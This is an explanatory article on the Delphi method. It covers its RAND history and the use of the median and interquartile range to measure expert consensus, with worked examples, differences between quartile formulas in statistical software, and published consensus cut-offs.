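# Median and interquartile range as measures of consensus in Delphi expert panels

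## How a Delphi panel works

The Delphi method collects the judgement of several experts, called a Delphi panel, without bringing them together in a room. A researcher sends every expert the same questions and returns a summary of the answers without names. The experts then answer again, keeping or changing their first answers. After a few such rounds, the researcher reports the group's position. When the answers are numbers, the researcher usually reports their median and interquartile range. The median is the middle answer once all the answers are in order, and it represents the group's view. The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the answers, and it shows how closely the experts agree.

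### Origins at RAND

The Delphi method comes from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked largely on military questions. Its staff wanted to know how to use expert opinion where no tested theory existed. *The Delphi Method* (Gordon, 2016) describes a little-known RAND project on horse racing. Tipsters publish forecasts daily and the results are known within 24 hours, so the researchers could look for a way to combine several tipsters' forecasts into one that was more accurate than any single tipster's.

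The early RAND studies dealt mainly with the statistics of pooling separate opinions. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, reports that he and Olaf Helmer added repeated rounds with feedback in 1953. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs* lists the seven members of their first panel: four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. They had to choose the best industrial targets for a Soviet attack on the United States and estimate how many atomic bombs would cut munitions output by a set amount. Brown (1968), in *Delphi Process*, reports that they answered five questionnaires about a week apart. The largest estimate was about 100 times the smallest at the start and about three times the smallest at the end, but the experts' target lists had only the steel industry in common.

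RAND released that work for open publication only in 1962. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) made the method popular. It published forecasts reaching fifty or more years ahead. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 of them, including the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, answered at least one questionnaire. Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart, and an average of 14.5 members replied per round.

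In 1969 Dalkey guessed that well over a hundred Delphi studies had recently been finished, were under way or were being planned. In the RAND report *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) judged the conventional method unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and wanted more rigorous questionnaire techniques to replace it. Dalkey thought the name, a joke about the Greek oracle, was misleading because he saw little that was oracular in the procedure.

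### Anonymity, feedback and a statistical answer

In *Delphi* (1967), Dalkey identifies three characteristics of the method: anonymity, controlled feedback and a statistical group response. He meant them to correct problems that arise in committees.

A committee tends to follow whichever member talks most, though psychologists had found little connection between talking a lot and knowing the subject. Delphi panellists answer a questionnaire privately, which removes the talkative member's advantage. In Gordon's account of the original design, no panellist knew who else was taking part. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) describes a weaker form of anonymity, in which the researcher passes opinions on to the group without saying whose they are.

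Controlled feedback deals with what Dalkey called noise, the large part of any discussion that serves individual or group interests and does not help solve the problem. Panellists in a Delphi study learn about one another only through the researcher, who normally sends them the median, the quartiles (the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the answers) and perhaps a digest of the arguments. This gives the researcher a good deal of influence. For example, Gordon and Helmer's panel had not yet agreed on 39 scientific breakthroughs after two rounds, and the two researchers used their own judgment to choose the 17 they thought deserved further questions.

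The researcher calculates the group's answer, called the statistical group response, from the members' individual final answers. Nobody has to sign a joint text, so there is less pressure to compromise. Dalkey expected a spread of opinion to remain after the last round and made no particular attempt to remove it. He thought it was probably more important that every member's opinion counts towards the result.

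### A machine that passes IQ tests

The best-known example comes from the automation panel of the 1964 study. *Analysis of the Future* (Helmer, 1967) describes it round by round. The panellists estimated the year in which a machine that could understand standard IQ tests and score above 150 would be available. "Understand" meant only that the machine could respond to the printed questions, which might come with diagrams.

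The first-round estimates spanned many decades, with the latest at 2100. The second questionnaire gave the panellists the median and interquartile range of those estimates and invited them to reconsider. Only those whose new answers fell outside the range had to explain why the date should be so much earlier or later than most of the group believed.

The answers to the second questionnaire were closer together. For the third, the researchers summarised the answers again and briefly described the reasons for the extreme positions. The panellists could give these reasons whatever weight they liked, but anyone still outside the range now had to explain why the opposing arguments had not persuaded them. In the fourth and final round, the panellists read these criticisms and could revise their answers once more. The final median was 1990 and the interquartile range was 1985 to 2000, so about a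 quarter of the panel expected the machine before 1985 and about a quarter expected it after 2000.

Helmer observed that when panellists had to justify extreme answers, those without strong convictions moved towards the median, while those who believed they had a good argument kept their estimates and defended them. The median moved to a much earlier date and the range shrank considerably, and he presumed that convincing arguments were the cause.

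The original report gives reason to doubt that persuasion alone produced the convergence, because Gordon and Helmer changed the question between rounds. They first asked about computers becoming the most significant intelligence on earth, and the upper quartile was "never". They then replaced this with the IQ test, which gave a median of 1995 and quartiles of 1985 and 2025. In the final questionnaire they added the definition of understanding, and the median moved to 1990, with quartiles of 1984 and 2000. (The lower quartile differs by a year from Helmer's later figure, and a first-round quartile of "never" does not fit his latest estimate of 2100.) Gordon and Helmer offered the case as an example of what clearer wording might achieve, but admitted that they had found no general pattern of success and that the membership of all six panels had fluctuated considerably between rounds. Nobody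 can now tell how much of the convergence came from persuasion, an easier question or changes in who answered.

Decades later, Gordon counted organ transplants, oral contraceptives and automatic translation among the study's successes, and fusion power and a manned landing on Mars among its failures. The IQ machine appears in neither list. Gordon also noted that the panel was wrong to forecast a world population below 6 billion in 2000; its forecast was about 5.1 billion.

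### Estimating a quantity and rating a statement

Gordon could draw up such lists because a date or a population figure has a true value. Even if that value lies far in the future, the error in the panel's median can be measured once it is known. For his experiments Dalkey chose questions with answers already in print, such as the number of telephones in use in Africa in 1965, so that he could measure the error at once. In his 1967 paper he reported that opinions converged whether or not he could check the answers. He could tell whether the median moved towards the truth only on questions he could check, and on those it did so more often than not.

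Researchers also use Delphi panels to rate statements or proposals, and these ratings usually can't be checked against a later outcome. They give the panel a list and ask for a score on each item. In Gordon's example, the question is how to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. A small group suggests means, such as new treaties or tighter customs controls, and the full panel rates each one from 1 (least effective and practical) to 10 (most).

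A rating scale is a short row of numbered points whose ends, and sometimes whose middle, are described in words. Panels use such scales to rate agreement, importance, desirability or appropriateness. A rating of 7 records how strongly one person leans towards one end, whereas an estimate of a year or a number of telephones refers to something outside the panel. The scale also limits how far apart answers can be. Two people using a scale from 1 to 9 can differ by at most eight points, however deeply they disagree, while answers to one of Dalkey's factual questions often differed by a factor of 10,000.

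The 1964 study already used ratings. Its automation panel proposed ten measures against unemployment and rated each for effectiveness, desirability and the probability that anyone would carry it out, in words such as "minor", "moderate" and "high". New types of employment ranked highest. Laws to protect household and service jobs from automation ranked last, with negative desirability. Effectiveness is a factual matter, on which later evidence could bear if a government tried the measure, but the panel rated it alongside desirability, which is not obviously factual.

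Rating has since become the more common use of the method in medicine, and medicine has become the field that uses the method most. In 2008, while Gordon's chapter was being prepared, a search for "Delphi study" in a large database of academic publications found 105 items, and health sciences were by far the biggest field. Niederberger and Spranger (2020), in *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences*, summarized twelve systematic reviews covering 883 Delphi studies. They write that technical and natural scientists use the method mainly to look at future developments, while health researchers often use it to find consensus. In the health studies, two or three rounds were most common, and most rating scales had five or nine points.

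Health researchers use panels when cost, ethics or practical obstacles rule out a clinical trial, or when experts disagree but doctors and patients still need guidance. Often they need a convention, such as a shared definition. In one study that Gordon cites, 28 back-pain researchers from 12 countries worked out standard definitions of low back pain so that surveys of its prevalence would be comparable. No observation could show such a definition to be false, though it might prove awkward to use. It is useful because researchers accept it, so the panel's agreement is itself the result, whereas in forecasting agreement is at most a sign that the estimate may be good.

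Dalkey did not think unanimity mattered, although he and Helmer contributed to the mistaken idea that a Delphi panel must reach agreement. Their first open paper described the aim as the "most reliable consensus" of a group of experts. Niederberger and Spranger think that defining the method by consensus alone is hardly tenable. Some researchers use a variant, the Policy Delphi, for the opposite purpose of finding out how far opinions diverge.

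### Why RAND chose the median

Dalkey's 1967 paper gives a practical reason for using the median: it had proved the most useful index RAND had tried for numerical estimates. His 1969 report adds an argument that he calls a near-tautology. Suppose that several experts estimate a number and there is no way to tell who knows most. Let M be the median of their estimates and T the true value. If T lies above M, then every estimate at or below M is at least as far from T as M is, and at least half of the estimates are at or below M. If T lies below M, the same holds for the estimates at or above M. So the median is always at least as close to the truth as half of the panel. When T lies within the range of the estimates, the median is usually closer than more than half of the panel, because some estimates on the far side of T are also further from T than M is.

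Suppose five experts on a hypothetical panel predict the year of an event, and their answers are 1980, 1985, 1990, 2000 and 2100. If the event happens in 2005, the median prediction, 1990, is off by 15 years, and only the expert who named 2000 came closer.

Dalkey pointed out that the arithmetic mean also has a guarantee, which is that its error is never larger than the average error of the individual estimates. He thought either the mean or the median could be the better choice, depending on the decision. But the mean was poorly suited to the answers RAND was collecting, because it is sensitive to extreme values, and where estimates differ by a factor of thousands, the largest few determine the result. In the invented panel, the mean is 2011, later than four of the five estimates. If the fifth expert had answered "never", as some of Gordon and Helmer's respondents did, the mean could not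 be calculated, but the median would still be 1990.

Dalkey also compared the median of anonymous answers with the answer a group agrees on in discussion, as a committee does. Ten graduate students, in two groups of five, answered twenty factual questions, half by anonymous questionnaire and half in structured discussion. The questionnaire median was closer to the truth on 13 questions and the agreed answer on 7. That difference is too small to prove much alone, though other experiments had similar results. Larger panels also gave more consistent results. When Dalkey drew pairs of groups at random from his respondents, the two groups' medians matched better as the groups grew.

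Gordon and Helmer discussed the objection that the median counts against a lone panellist with an unusual forecast, who may turn out to be right. They replied that the method rejects an outlying opinion only when its holder fails to justify it to the others. But they granted that in their own study they had not pressed hard enough for the reasons behind minority opinions.

The near-tautology needs a true value T, and a rating of how desirable or important something is may not have one. Dalkey dealt with this by assuming that there is a "correct" judgement the panel is trying to reach, in which case the median rating is at least as likely to be correct as the ratings of half the members. He proposed three tests of whether the assumption is reasonable: the ratings should not be scattered evenly over the scale or clustered at both ends, they should converge when the panel sees its own results,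 and two similar panels should arrive at similar ratings. A panel could pass all three tests and still share a prejudice, so the tests are weaker than a comparison with the facts. Dalkey had not yet run them in 1969, but he mentioned some evidence that feedback produces very little convergence when people are simply stating how they feel about a question.

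## Calculating the median and interquartile range

Dalkey defended the median for estimates of real quantities, such as a number of telephones. Ratings need a separate argument because a rating scale only puts answers in order. On a scale from 1 to 9, an 8 is more favourable than a 7, but the step from 7 to 8 may not mean as much to a panellist as the step from 8 to 9. Finding a median or quartile requires little more than putting the ratings in order, whereas a mean adds them together and so treats every step as equal.

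### Definitions and a worked example

When the number of ratings, n, is odd, the median is the rating in position (n + 1)/2 of the sorted list. When n is even, the median is halfway between the two middle ratings.

With n ratings ordered from lowest to highest, a common formula puts the lower quartile at position 1 + (n − 1)/4 and the upper quartile at position 1 + 3(n − 1)/4. These positions are often not whole numbers. For twelve ratings, the lower quartile is at position 3.75, three-quarters of the way from the third rating to the fourth, and the upper quartile is at position 9.25, a quarter of the way from the ninth to the tenth. The interquartile range (IQR) is the upper quartile minus the lower quartile.

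On a hypothetical panel, twelve experts rate four statements from 1 (complete disagreement) to 9 (complete agreement). The table gives their ratings in order, with the mean and standard deviation for comparison. The standard deviation measures how far ratings typically lie from their mean.

| Statement | Ratings in order | Median | Lower quartile | Upper quartile | IQR | Mean | Standard deviation |
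|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 9 | 7.5 | 7 | 8 | 1 | 7.5 | 0.8 |
| B | 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 7, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 5 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| C | 1, 1, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 7.0 | 2.8 |
| D | 1, 2, 2, 2, 4, 5, 5, 6, 8, 8, 9, 9 | 5 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 5.1 | 2.9 |

For statement A, the sixth and seventh ratings are 7 and 8, so the median is 7.5. The third and fourth ratings are both 7 and the ninth and tenth are both 8, so the IQR is 8 − 7 = 1. For statement B, the two middle ratings are 3 and 7, so the median is 5, which no expert gave. Statement C has an IQR of 0 even though two experts gave the lowest possible rating. Statement D has the same median and IQR as B, which matters when a panel splits into camps.

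### Why not the mean and standard deviation?

Statement A has a higher mean (7.5) than statement C (7.0), but this ranking assumes that the steps between ratings are equal. Suppose the experts keep 9 for exceptional cases, so that the step from 8 to 9 is as large as eight ordinary steps. A 9 then counts as 16, which raises the mean of A to 8.1 and the mean of C to 8.2, so C is ahead although nobody has changed a rating. The medians put C ahead whatever the size of the steps, because the median of C is 8 and the median of A is between 7 and 8.

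Subtracting one quartile from the other to get the IQR assumes that the points on the rating scale are evenly spaced. Quartiles of 4 and 5 give the same IQR as quartiles of 8 and 9, even if panellists see a much larger difference between 8 and 9. Averaging two different middle ratings to get the median makes the same assumption. Researchers can avoid it by reporting both quartiles, and both middle ratings when they differ.

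Extreme ratings also affect the median and IQR less than they affect the mean and standard deviation. If the two experts who gave statement C a 1 had given it an 8, the mean would have been 8.2 instead of 7.0 and the standard deviation 0.4 instead of 2.8, but the median and IQR would still have been 8 and 0. This resistance to extreme values matters less for ratings than it did for Dalkey's estimates, some of which differed by a factor of thousands, because on a scale from 1 to 9 one member of a panel of twelve can move the mean by at most two-thirds of a point. It also means that a reader who sees only a median of 8 and an IQR of 0 can't tell that two of the twelve experts rejected the statement outright.

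### Different software, different quartiles

Statisticians agree on how to calculate a median but not a quartile. The formula above is usually called inclusive. The exclusive formula puts the lower quartile in place (n + 1)/4 and the upper quartile in place 3(n + 1)/4. Suppose eleven experts rate a statement on a scale from 1 to 5 and give ratings of 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, and 5.

| Formula | Lower quartile | Upper quartile | IQR |
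|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusive | place 3.5, value 3.5 | place 8.5, value 4.5 | 1 |
| Exclusive | place 3, value 3 | place 9, value 5 | 2 |

The inclusive formula is the default in the statistical language R and, according to SAS (2021), in Julia and the Python packages SciPy and NumPy. Minitab and SPSS, two statistics packages common in health and social research, use the exclusive formula, according to documentation from the software company TIBCO. Microsoft Excel has a function for each, QUARTILE.INC and QUARTILE.EXC. If a panel defines consensus as an IQR of at most 1, the eleven ratings meet that threshold in R but not in SPSS.

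SAS's *Sample quantiles* (2017) compares nine definitions from common statistical packages, three that round to an actual rating and six that interpolate between ratings. For the eleven ratings above, the nine definitions give six different IQRs, ranging from 1 to 2. Only two definitions give exactly 1, and the SAS default gives 2. SAS and R users can choose any of the nine, but most keep the default and may not know they have a choice.

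The list of nine definitions comes from *Sample Quantiles in Statistical Packages* (1996), in which Hyndman and Fan argued that all packages should adopt one standard definition. They also noticed that a single package often used one definition to calculate a quantile (the general name for cut-off points such as quartiles) and another to draw a box plot. According to the R documentation, they recommended the definition numbered type 8 in R, but R's default is still type 7, the inclusive formula. Type 8 would give the eleven ratings an IQR of about 1.67.

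For any panel size, the exclusive formula places each quartile half a place further from the median than the inclusive formula does, so its IQR is always at least as large. The two formulas give the same result when the ratings on either side of each quartile are equal, as they are for all four statements in the first table. The choice matters most in small panels, where half a place is more likely to fall on a boundary between two different ratings. If a report states an IQR without the formula or the software, readers cannot check a borderline result.

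### How far the numbers move in a small panel

The median and IQR are exact for the twelve experts who answered, but researchers usually want to know what experts in the field think. Another twelve equally qualified people would have given somewhat different ratings. This sampling error can be large because Delphi panels are small. Shang (2023), in *Use of Delphi in health sciences research*, found that most have between 8 and 20 members and noted that each person in a panel of 10 supplies 10% of the responses.

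One or two ratings can change the IQR of statement C without changing its median of 8. If one of the experts who rated it 8 had rated it 1, the IQR would rise from 0 to 1.75 (or 5.25 by the exclusive formula). If two of them had, it would rise to 7.

The opposite happens with statement B. If one expert changes a 3 to an 8, the median rises from 5 to 7.5, while the IQR stays at 6 and the mean rises by only 0.4. If instead one of the experts who answered 2 doesn't return the next questionnaire, the median of the remaining eleven ratings is 7. So the median is stable when a few ratings change only if many other ratings lie close to it.

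For answers on a continuous scale, the standard error of the median (its typical sampling error) is about 1/(2f√n), where n is the number of experts and f is the density of opinion at the median, meaning the share of experts per point of the scale there. When few experts hold views near the median, f is small and the error is large. Because of the square root, a panel must be four times as large to halve the error.

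The IQR is less stable than the median because it depends on the two quartiles, where there are usually fewer ratings than near the median. If opinion in the field follows a bell curve, the standard error of the IQR is about 1.17/√n times the IQR, where n is the number of panelists. That is more than a third of the IQR in a panel of 10 and about a quarter in a panel of 20.

A bootstrap estimates the sampling error from the ratings themselves. A computer draws twelve ratings at random from the panel's twelve, putting each one back before it draws the next, so that some ratings turn up several times and others not at all. It calculates the median and IQR of the draw, and then repeats the process many times. With so few different ratings, the chances for the statements in the first table follow directly from the binomial distribution:

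- **Statement A:** The median is 7 in about 39% of draws, 7.5 in 23% and 8 in 39%. It hardly ever takes another value.
- **Statement B:** The median is 3 or lower in about 39% of draws and 7 or higher in another 39%. It lies between 4.5 and 5.5 in only 23%.
- **Statement C:** The median is 8 in about 98% of draws. The IQR is at most 1 in 68%, between 1.75 and 2.75 in 20%, and at least 7 in about one draw in eight.

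Akins, Tolson and Cole (2005), in *Stability of response characteristics of a Delphi panel*, applied a bootstrap to a real panel of 23 experts in healthcare quality and patient safety, who had rated 54 items from 1 to 4 for importance. They compared the means and standard deviations of the original ratings with those from 1,000 and 2,000 resamples, and concluded that a small panel of similarly trained experts gives stable results. Part of the match between the two sets of figures is automatic, because the average of many resamples is close to the average of the original ratings for any panel. The researchers also warned that a bootstrap may be inaccurate for fewer than 20 people or very lopsided ratings, so the percentages for the invented panel of twelve are only a rough guide.

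A better test draws small panels from a large one. Manyara, Purvis and colleagues (2024) did this in *Sample size in multistakeholder Delphi surveys*, using the first rounds of three surveys, which had 175, 333 and 553 participants with usable data. Two surveys dealt with how to report clinical trials and one with which outcomes to measure in burn care. For each panel size, they drew 1,000 random samples and counted how many items kept the median they had in the full survey. On average, 68% of the medians stayed the same in panels of 20, 76% in panels of 40 and 81% in panels of 60. Doubling the panel from 80 to 160 added only about 3 percentage points.

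A panel of 20 therefore failed to reproduce about a third of the medians. The standard is strict, because a median that moved from 8 to 7.5 counted as a failure just like one that moved from 8 to 3. Results also depended on who was on the panel. In the survey on trials that use substitute measures of benefit, panels of 80 methodologists or 80 clinicians reproduced 86% of their group's medians, while panels of 80 researchers reproduced only 73% of theirs. Manyara and colleagues concluded that panels need to be larger where consensus is harder to reach.

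These calculations don't account for how researchers recruit a panel. Researchers choose members for their expertise, and Shang notes that people with a strong interest in the topic are more likely to take part. If the members lean one way for that reason, a larger panel recruited in the same way will too, even though its sampling error will be smaller.

### Disagreement between experts and the uncertainty of each expert

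Panels that forecast a date or a quantity also use the IQR, which measures the spread between the experts' best guesses. Readers can easily mistake it for a measure of how sure each expert is. Each expert on the 1964 automation panel gave one year for the arrival of a machine that could pass IQ tests, and the final IQR of 1985 to 2000 was the spread between those years. If twelve experts all answer 2035, the IQR is zero, even if each privately thinks the event could come at any time between 2028 and 2060. Twelve experts who are each certain of a different year would produce a wide IQR.

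To measure both things, a researcher has to ask each expert for more than one number. The Forecasting Research Institute does this in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, though the survey is not a Delphi study. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three surveys, with a panel of 339 experts. For many quantities, each expert gives a median forecast, a lower value and a higher value. The expert sees a 25% chance that the outcome will fall below the lower value and a 25% chance that it will exceed the higher one.

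One question was what share of working hours in the United States generative AI would assist in 2030. The median expert answered 18%. Murphy and colleagues then give three ranges around that figure:

| Measure | Range | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| IQR of the experts' median forecasts | 9% to 30% | Disagreement between experts |
| Median of the experts' own lower and higher values | 9% to 28% | The uncertainty of a typical expert |
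| Middle half of all the forecasts pooled together | 7.3% to 34.6% | Both combined |

It is a coincidence that the ranges in the top two rows are so similar. They answer different questions, and neither includes the other. For the pooled range, the researchers fitted a probability distribution to each expert's answers and combined all the distributions into one. The variance of such a mixture (the square of its standard deviation) has two parts:

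total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means

For the question on working hours, the experts' own uncertainty made up 53% of the total variation and disagreement between them made up 47%. Across all the questions that allowed the comparison, the shares were 49% and 51%. A reader who takes the IQR of the best guesses as the range of likely outcomes therefore leaves out about half of the variation. The exact shares depend on the shape of the fitted distributions, especially in the tails, so Murphy and colleagues also report the simpler ranges.

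The balance between individual uncertainty and disagreement can differ between groups. Murphy and colleagues asked both the experts and members of the public what share of American ride-hailing trips autonomous vehicles would provide in 2030. Individual uncertainty accounted for 53% of the variation among the experts but only 34% among the public, where most of the variation came from people disagreeing with one another.

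Reports don't always make clear whether a range is an IQR of the experts' estimates or the uncertainty of a typical expert. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports when experts expect artificial general intelligence, defined roughly as commercial AI that outperforms strong human professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a comparable cost. Assuming that it arrives before 2100, the median year is 2050, with a 25% probability by 2039 and a 75% probability by 2065. These probabilities describe the uncertainty of a typical expert, but someone used to Delphi reports might read 2039 to 2065 as an IQR and conclude that a quarter of the experts expect it before 2039. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) uses the same form. Its median expert gives a 25% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or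 the European Union will have restricted the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, a 50% chance by 2030 and a 75% chance by 2034.

Evidence from economics suggests that the IQR of experts' best guesses, which measures their disagreement, is a poor substitute for a measure of their individual uncertainty. Rich and Tracy (2018), in *A Closer Look at the Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement*, examined forecasts of growth, inflation and unemployment that professional forecasters gave the European Central Bank. They found almost no meaningful relationship between disagreement and individual uncertainty, in both calm and turbulent periods.

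An expert who rates a statement 5 may firmly hold a middle position or may be torn between 2 and 8, and the IQR treats both answers the same. Some Delphi researchers therefore ask about confidence separately. In *Preparing, conducting, and analyzing Delphi surveys*, Beiderbeck, Frevel and colleagues (2021) describe a study of how the COVID-19 pandemic would affect European football. Its 110 experts judged the probability, desirability and impact of each development and also rated their own confidence from 1 to 5.

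## Rules that turn the numbers into a verdict

Researchers use a consensus rule to decide whether a statement goes into a guideline, based on the median and IQR of the panel's ratings. Under the usual rule, the median must reach a cut-off, which shows that the panel endorses the statement, and the IQR must not exceed another cut-off, which shows that the panellists agree with one another.

Kirschbaum, Barnett and Cross (2019), in *Q sample construction*, used such a rule to choose opinion statements for a study of people dependent on over-the-counter codeine. Fifteen addiction experts rated how important it was to include each of 111 statements, from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important). The researchers accepted a statement if its median was at least 4 and its IQR at most 1. In the first round, 28 statements met both conditions. Another 38 had a high enough median but too wide an IQR,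 so the experts rated them again, along with three that panellists had suggested. Eighteen of these 41 passed. The other 45 original statements had medians below 4 and dropped out after one round, regardless of their IQR.

### Why a rule needs both numbers

A panel can agree that something is unimportant. If twelve experts all rate a statement 1, the lowest score for importance, the IQR is 0, which is perfect agreement, but that agreement is not a reason to include the statement in a guideline.

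*The development of an internet-based outpatient cardiac rehabilitation intervention* (Vandelanotte, Dwyer and colleagues, 2010) treats how closely experts agreed separately from how highly they rated each item. More than 40 experts rated 162 possible features of an online programme for heart patients on a 5-point scale. After the last round, 120 features had an IQR of 0, but only 93 of those had the highest possible median, 5. The experts agreed just as closely on a lower rating for the other 27. They considered online forums, PowerPoint presentations and incentives among the least relevant features.

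The median alone can't establish consensus either, because it doesn't show how many panellists' ratings are far from it. Shawahna (2021), in *Using a mixed method to develop consensus-based aims, contents, intended learning outcomes*, applied a three-outcome rule to proposals for a planned epilepsy course for nurses. Thirty-five panellists, including teachers, nurses, students and patients, rated each proposal from 1 (complete disagreement) to 9 (complete agreement). A proposal with an IQR of at most 2 was included if its median was 7 to 9 and excluded if its median was 1 to 3. All others were "equivocal" and went to a second round.

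Two proposed goals for a nursing course on epilepsy failed in the first round for different reasons. Teaching nurses the causes of epilepsy had a median of 7, but its quartiles were 6 and 9, so the IQR of 3 was too wide. Teaching them to describe the types of epilepsy had quartiles of 5 and 7, and that IQR of 2 was narrow enough, but the median of 6 was too low. In the second round, the median for causes rose to 8, with quartiles of 7 and 9, and the median for types rose to 7, with quartiles of 6 and 8. Both goals went into the course.

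The category "equivocal" covers both shared indifference and open disagreement. A proposal is equivocal if every panellist rates it 5, and also if half the panel rates it 2 and half rates it 8. If a researcher reports only the category, readers can't tell which occurred, though the RAND/UCLA method treats the two as separate verdicts.

### Cut-offs that contradict each other

Researchers disagree about what a given IQR means. Vandelanotte and colleagues regarded an IQR of 2 on a 5-point scale as moderate consensus, while Lemos, Stewart and colleagues (2026), in *Expert consensus on passive heating interventions to promote skeletal muscle strength*, regarded it as a sign of dispersed opinion. Their ten experts ranked statements from 1 to 5 instead of rating them. The IQR only described how strongly the experts agreed, and the verdict depended on whether at least 70% ranked a statement first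 or second.

Beiderbeck and colleagues propose that the IQR should be at most 25% of the scale. They give 25 as the limit for a scale from 0 to 100 and 1.25 for a scale from 1 to 5. These examples are inconsistent, because a quarter of the distance from 1 to 5 is 1. The figure of 1.25 is a quarter of the number of points on the scale.

Suppose three of twelve experts give a rating of 3, five give 4 and four give 5. By the inclusive formula, the quartiles are 3.75 and 5, so the IQR is 1.25. That counts as consensus under Beiderbeck and colleagues' rule but not under Kirschbaum and colleagues'.

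McGlinchey, Early and colleagues (2023), in *Updating international consensus on best practice in care of the dying*, combined the IQR with the median and with percentage agreement, the share of panellists whose rating falls in a chosen part of the scale. They defined four levels:

| Level of agreement | Median (scale of 1 to 5) | Percentage agreement | IQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 5 | at least 80% | 0 |
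| High | 4 or 5 | at least 80% | 1 |
| Moderate | 4 or lower | 60% to 79% | 1 |
| Low | below 4 | below 60% | above 1 |

Some results fit none of these levels. If three of ten panellists answer 3 and seven answer 5, the median is 5, 70% agree and the IQR is 1.5.

The published cut-offs compare as follows:

| Source | Scale | Meaning of the IQR |
|---|---|---|
| Vandelanotte and colleagues, 2010 | 1 to 5 | 0 high, 1 good, 2 moderate consensus |
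| Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2019 | 1 to 5 | up to 1, consensus |
| Beiderbeck and colleagues, 2021 | 1 to 5 | up to 1.25, consensus |
| Shawahna, 2021 | 1 to 9 | up to 2, consensus |
| McGlinchey and colleagues, 2023 | 1 to 5 | 0 very high, 1 high or moderate, above 1 low agreement |
| Lemos and colleagues, 2026 | ranks 1 to 5 | 0 strong, 1 moderate, 2 or more dispersed |

One way to judge these numbers is to compare them with the IQR of a panel whose members do not agree at all and spread themselves evenly over the scale. On a scale from 1 to 5, that panel's quartiles would be 2 and 4, and its IQR would be 2. Vandelanotte's rule could therefore label a panel with no common view as having moderate consensus, so the stricter reading is better. On a scale from 1 to 9, an even spread gives quartiles of 3 and 7 and an IQR of 4. Shawahna's limit of 2 is half of that, and a limit of 1 is half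 of the even-spread IQR on five points, so the two limits are about equally strict.

### Where "at most 1" came from

Kirschbaum and colleagues took their IQR cut-off from a 2012 review of consensus measurement by Heiko von der Gracht, who reported that an IQR of 1 or less was a suitable indicator of consensus on scales of four or five units. They then checked the sources behind his claim.

Von der Gracht and several others relied on two older studies, Raskin (1994) and Rayens and Hahn (2000). Both set a limit of 1 on the interquartile deviation, which is half the IQR, so the equivalent limit on the IQR is 2. Neither study reported using a 5-point scale. Other researchers, including Vandelanotte and colleagues, cited Linstone and Turoff's 1975 handbook on the Delphi method, but Kirschbaum and colleagues found that it only mentions an IQR of no more than 2 units on a 10-point scale.

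So the best-known cut-off, an IQR of 1, seems to have come partly from confusing two measures, one twice the size of the other. The mistake did some good, because the limit from the 1994 and 2000 studies would otherwise be an IQR of 2 on a 5-point scale, which a panel spread evenly over the scale would meet. The handbook's limit of 2 on a ten-point scale gives the cut-off of 1 some indirect support. That limit is 40% of the IQR of an evenly spread panel, which is 5 on ten points. The same percentage on a 5-point scale gives a limit of 0.8, which is close to 1.

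Kirschbaum and colleagues kept the IQR cut-off of 1 despite their findings and called their median cut-off of 4 a pragmatic choice. They noted that Delphi studies have no universally accepted criteria for consensus. Von der Gracht later co-wrote the paper by Beiderbeck and colleagues, who acknowledge that researchers interpret the IQR in several ways.

### How often researchers state a rule, and which one

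Diamond, Grant and colleagues (2014), in *Defining consensus*, examined a random sample of 100 Delphi studies published in English between 2000 and 2009. Researchers set out to assess consensus in 98 of the studies but defined it in only 72, and in 64 of those they did so in advance. The most common definition was percentage agreement, used in 25 studies, and the median threshold was 75%. In 86 studies the researchers concluded that the panel had reached consensus, but they had set a threshold value beforehand in only 42 of those.

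The other 44 claims of consensus are hard to assess, because a researcher who chooses the rule after seeing the ratings can, even unintentionally, choose one that the favoured statements pass.

Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, examined 287 health studies published between 2018 and April 2021. They admitted only studies that stated a criterion for consensus, so their review can't show how many omit one. There are signs that the omission was still common: they excluded 194 of 490 papers because either the criterion or the basic features of a Delphi study were unclear. Among the 287 that remained, they counted the following:

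| Criterion for consensus | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement, in any form | 232 | 81% |
| A measure of central tendency, such as the median or mean | 60 | 21% |
| A measure of spread, such as the IQR or standard deviation | 57 | 20% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some studies combined criteria. Only 103 studies (36%) reported setting the rule in advance, and 176 (61%) did not say when they set it. The 36% looks worse than the 64 in 100 that Diamond and colleagues found, but the reviewers may have counted differently, and a study that doesn't mention the timing may still have set its rule at the start.

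Studies also apply percentage agreement differently. Of the 287 studies, 129 counted ratings on neighbouring points, such as 4 and 5, together, and 40 counted a single point. Another 37 set extra conditions, for example that few panellists may choose the opposite end of the scale, and 35 didn't make clear which ratings counted. Thresholds ranged from 40% to 100%, and the most common were 70% (87 studies), 80% (67) and 75% (49).

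### Percentage agreement against the IQR

The eleven ratings that produced different IQRs in different software (three 3s, five 4s and three 5s) can also pass or fail depending on the agreement rule. Eight of the eleven experts (73%) rated the statement 4 or 5, so it passes at a threshold of 70% and fails at 75% or 80%. If only the most common single rating counts, agreement is 45%.

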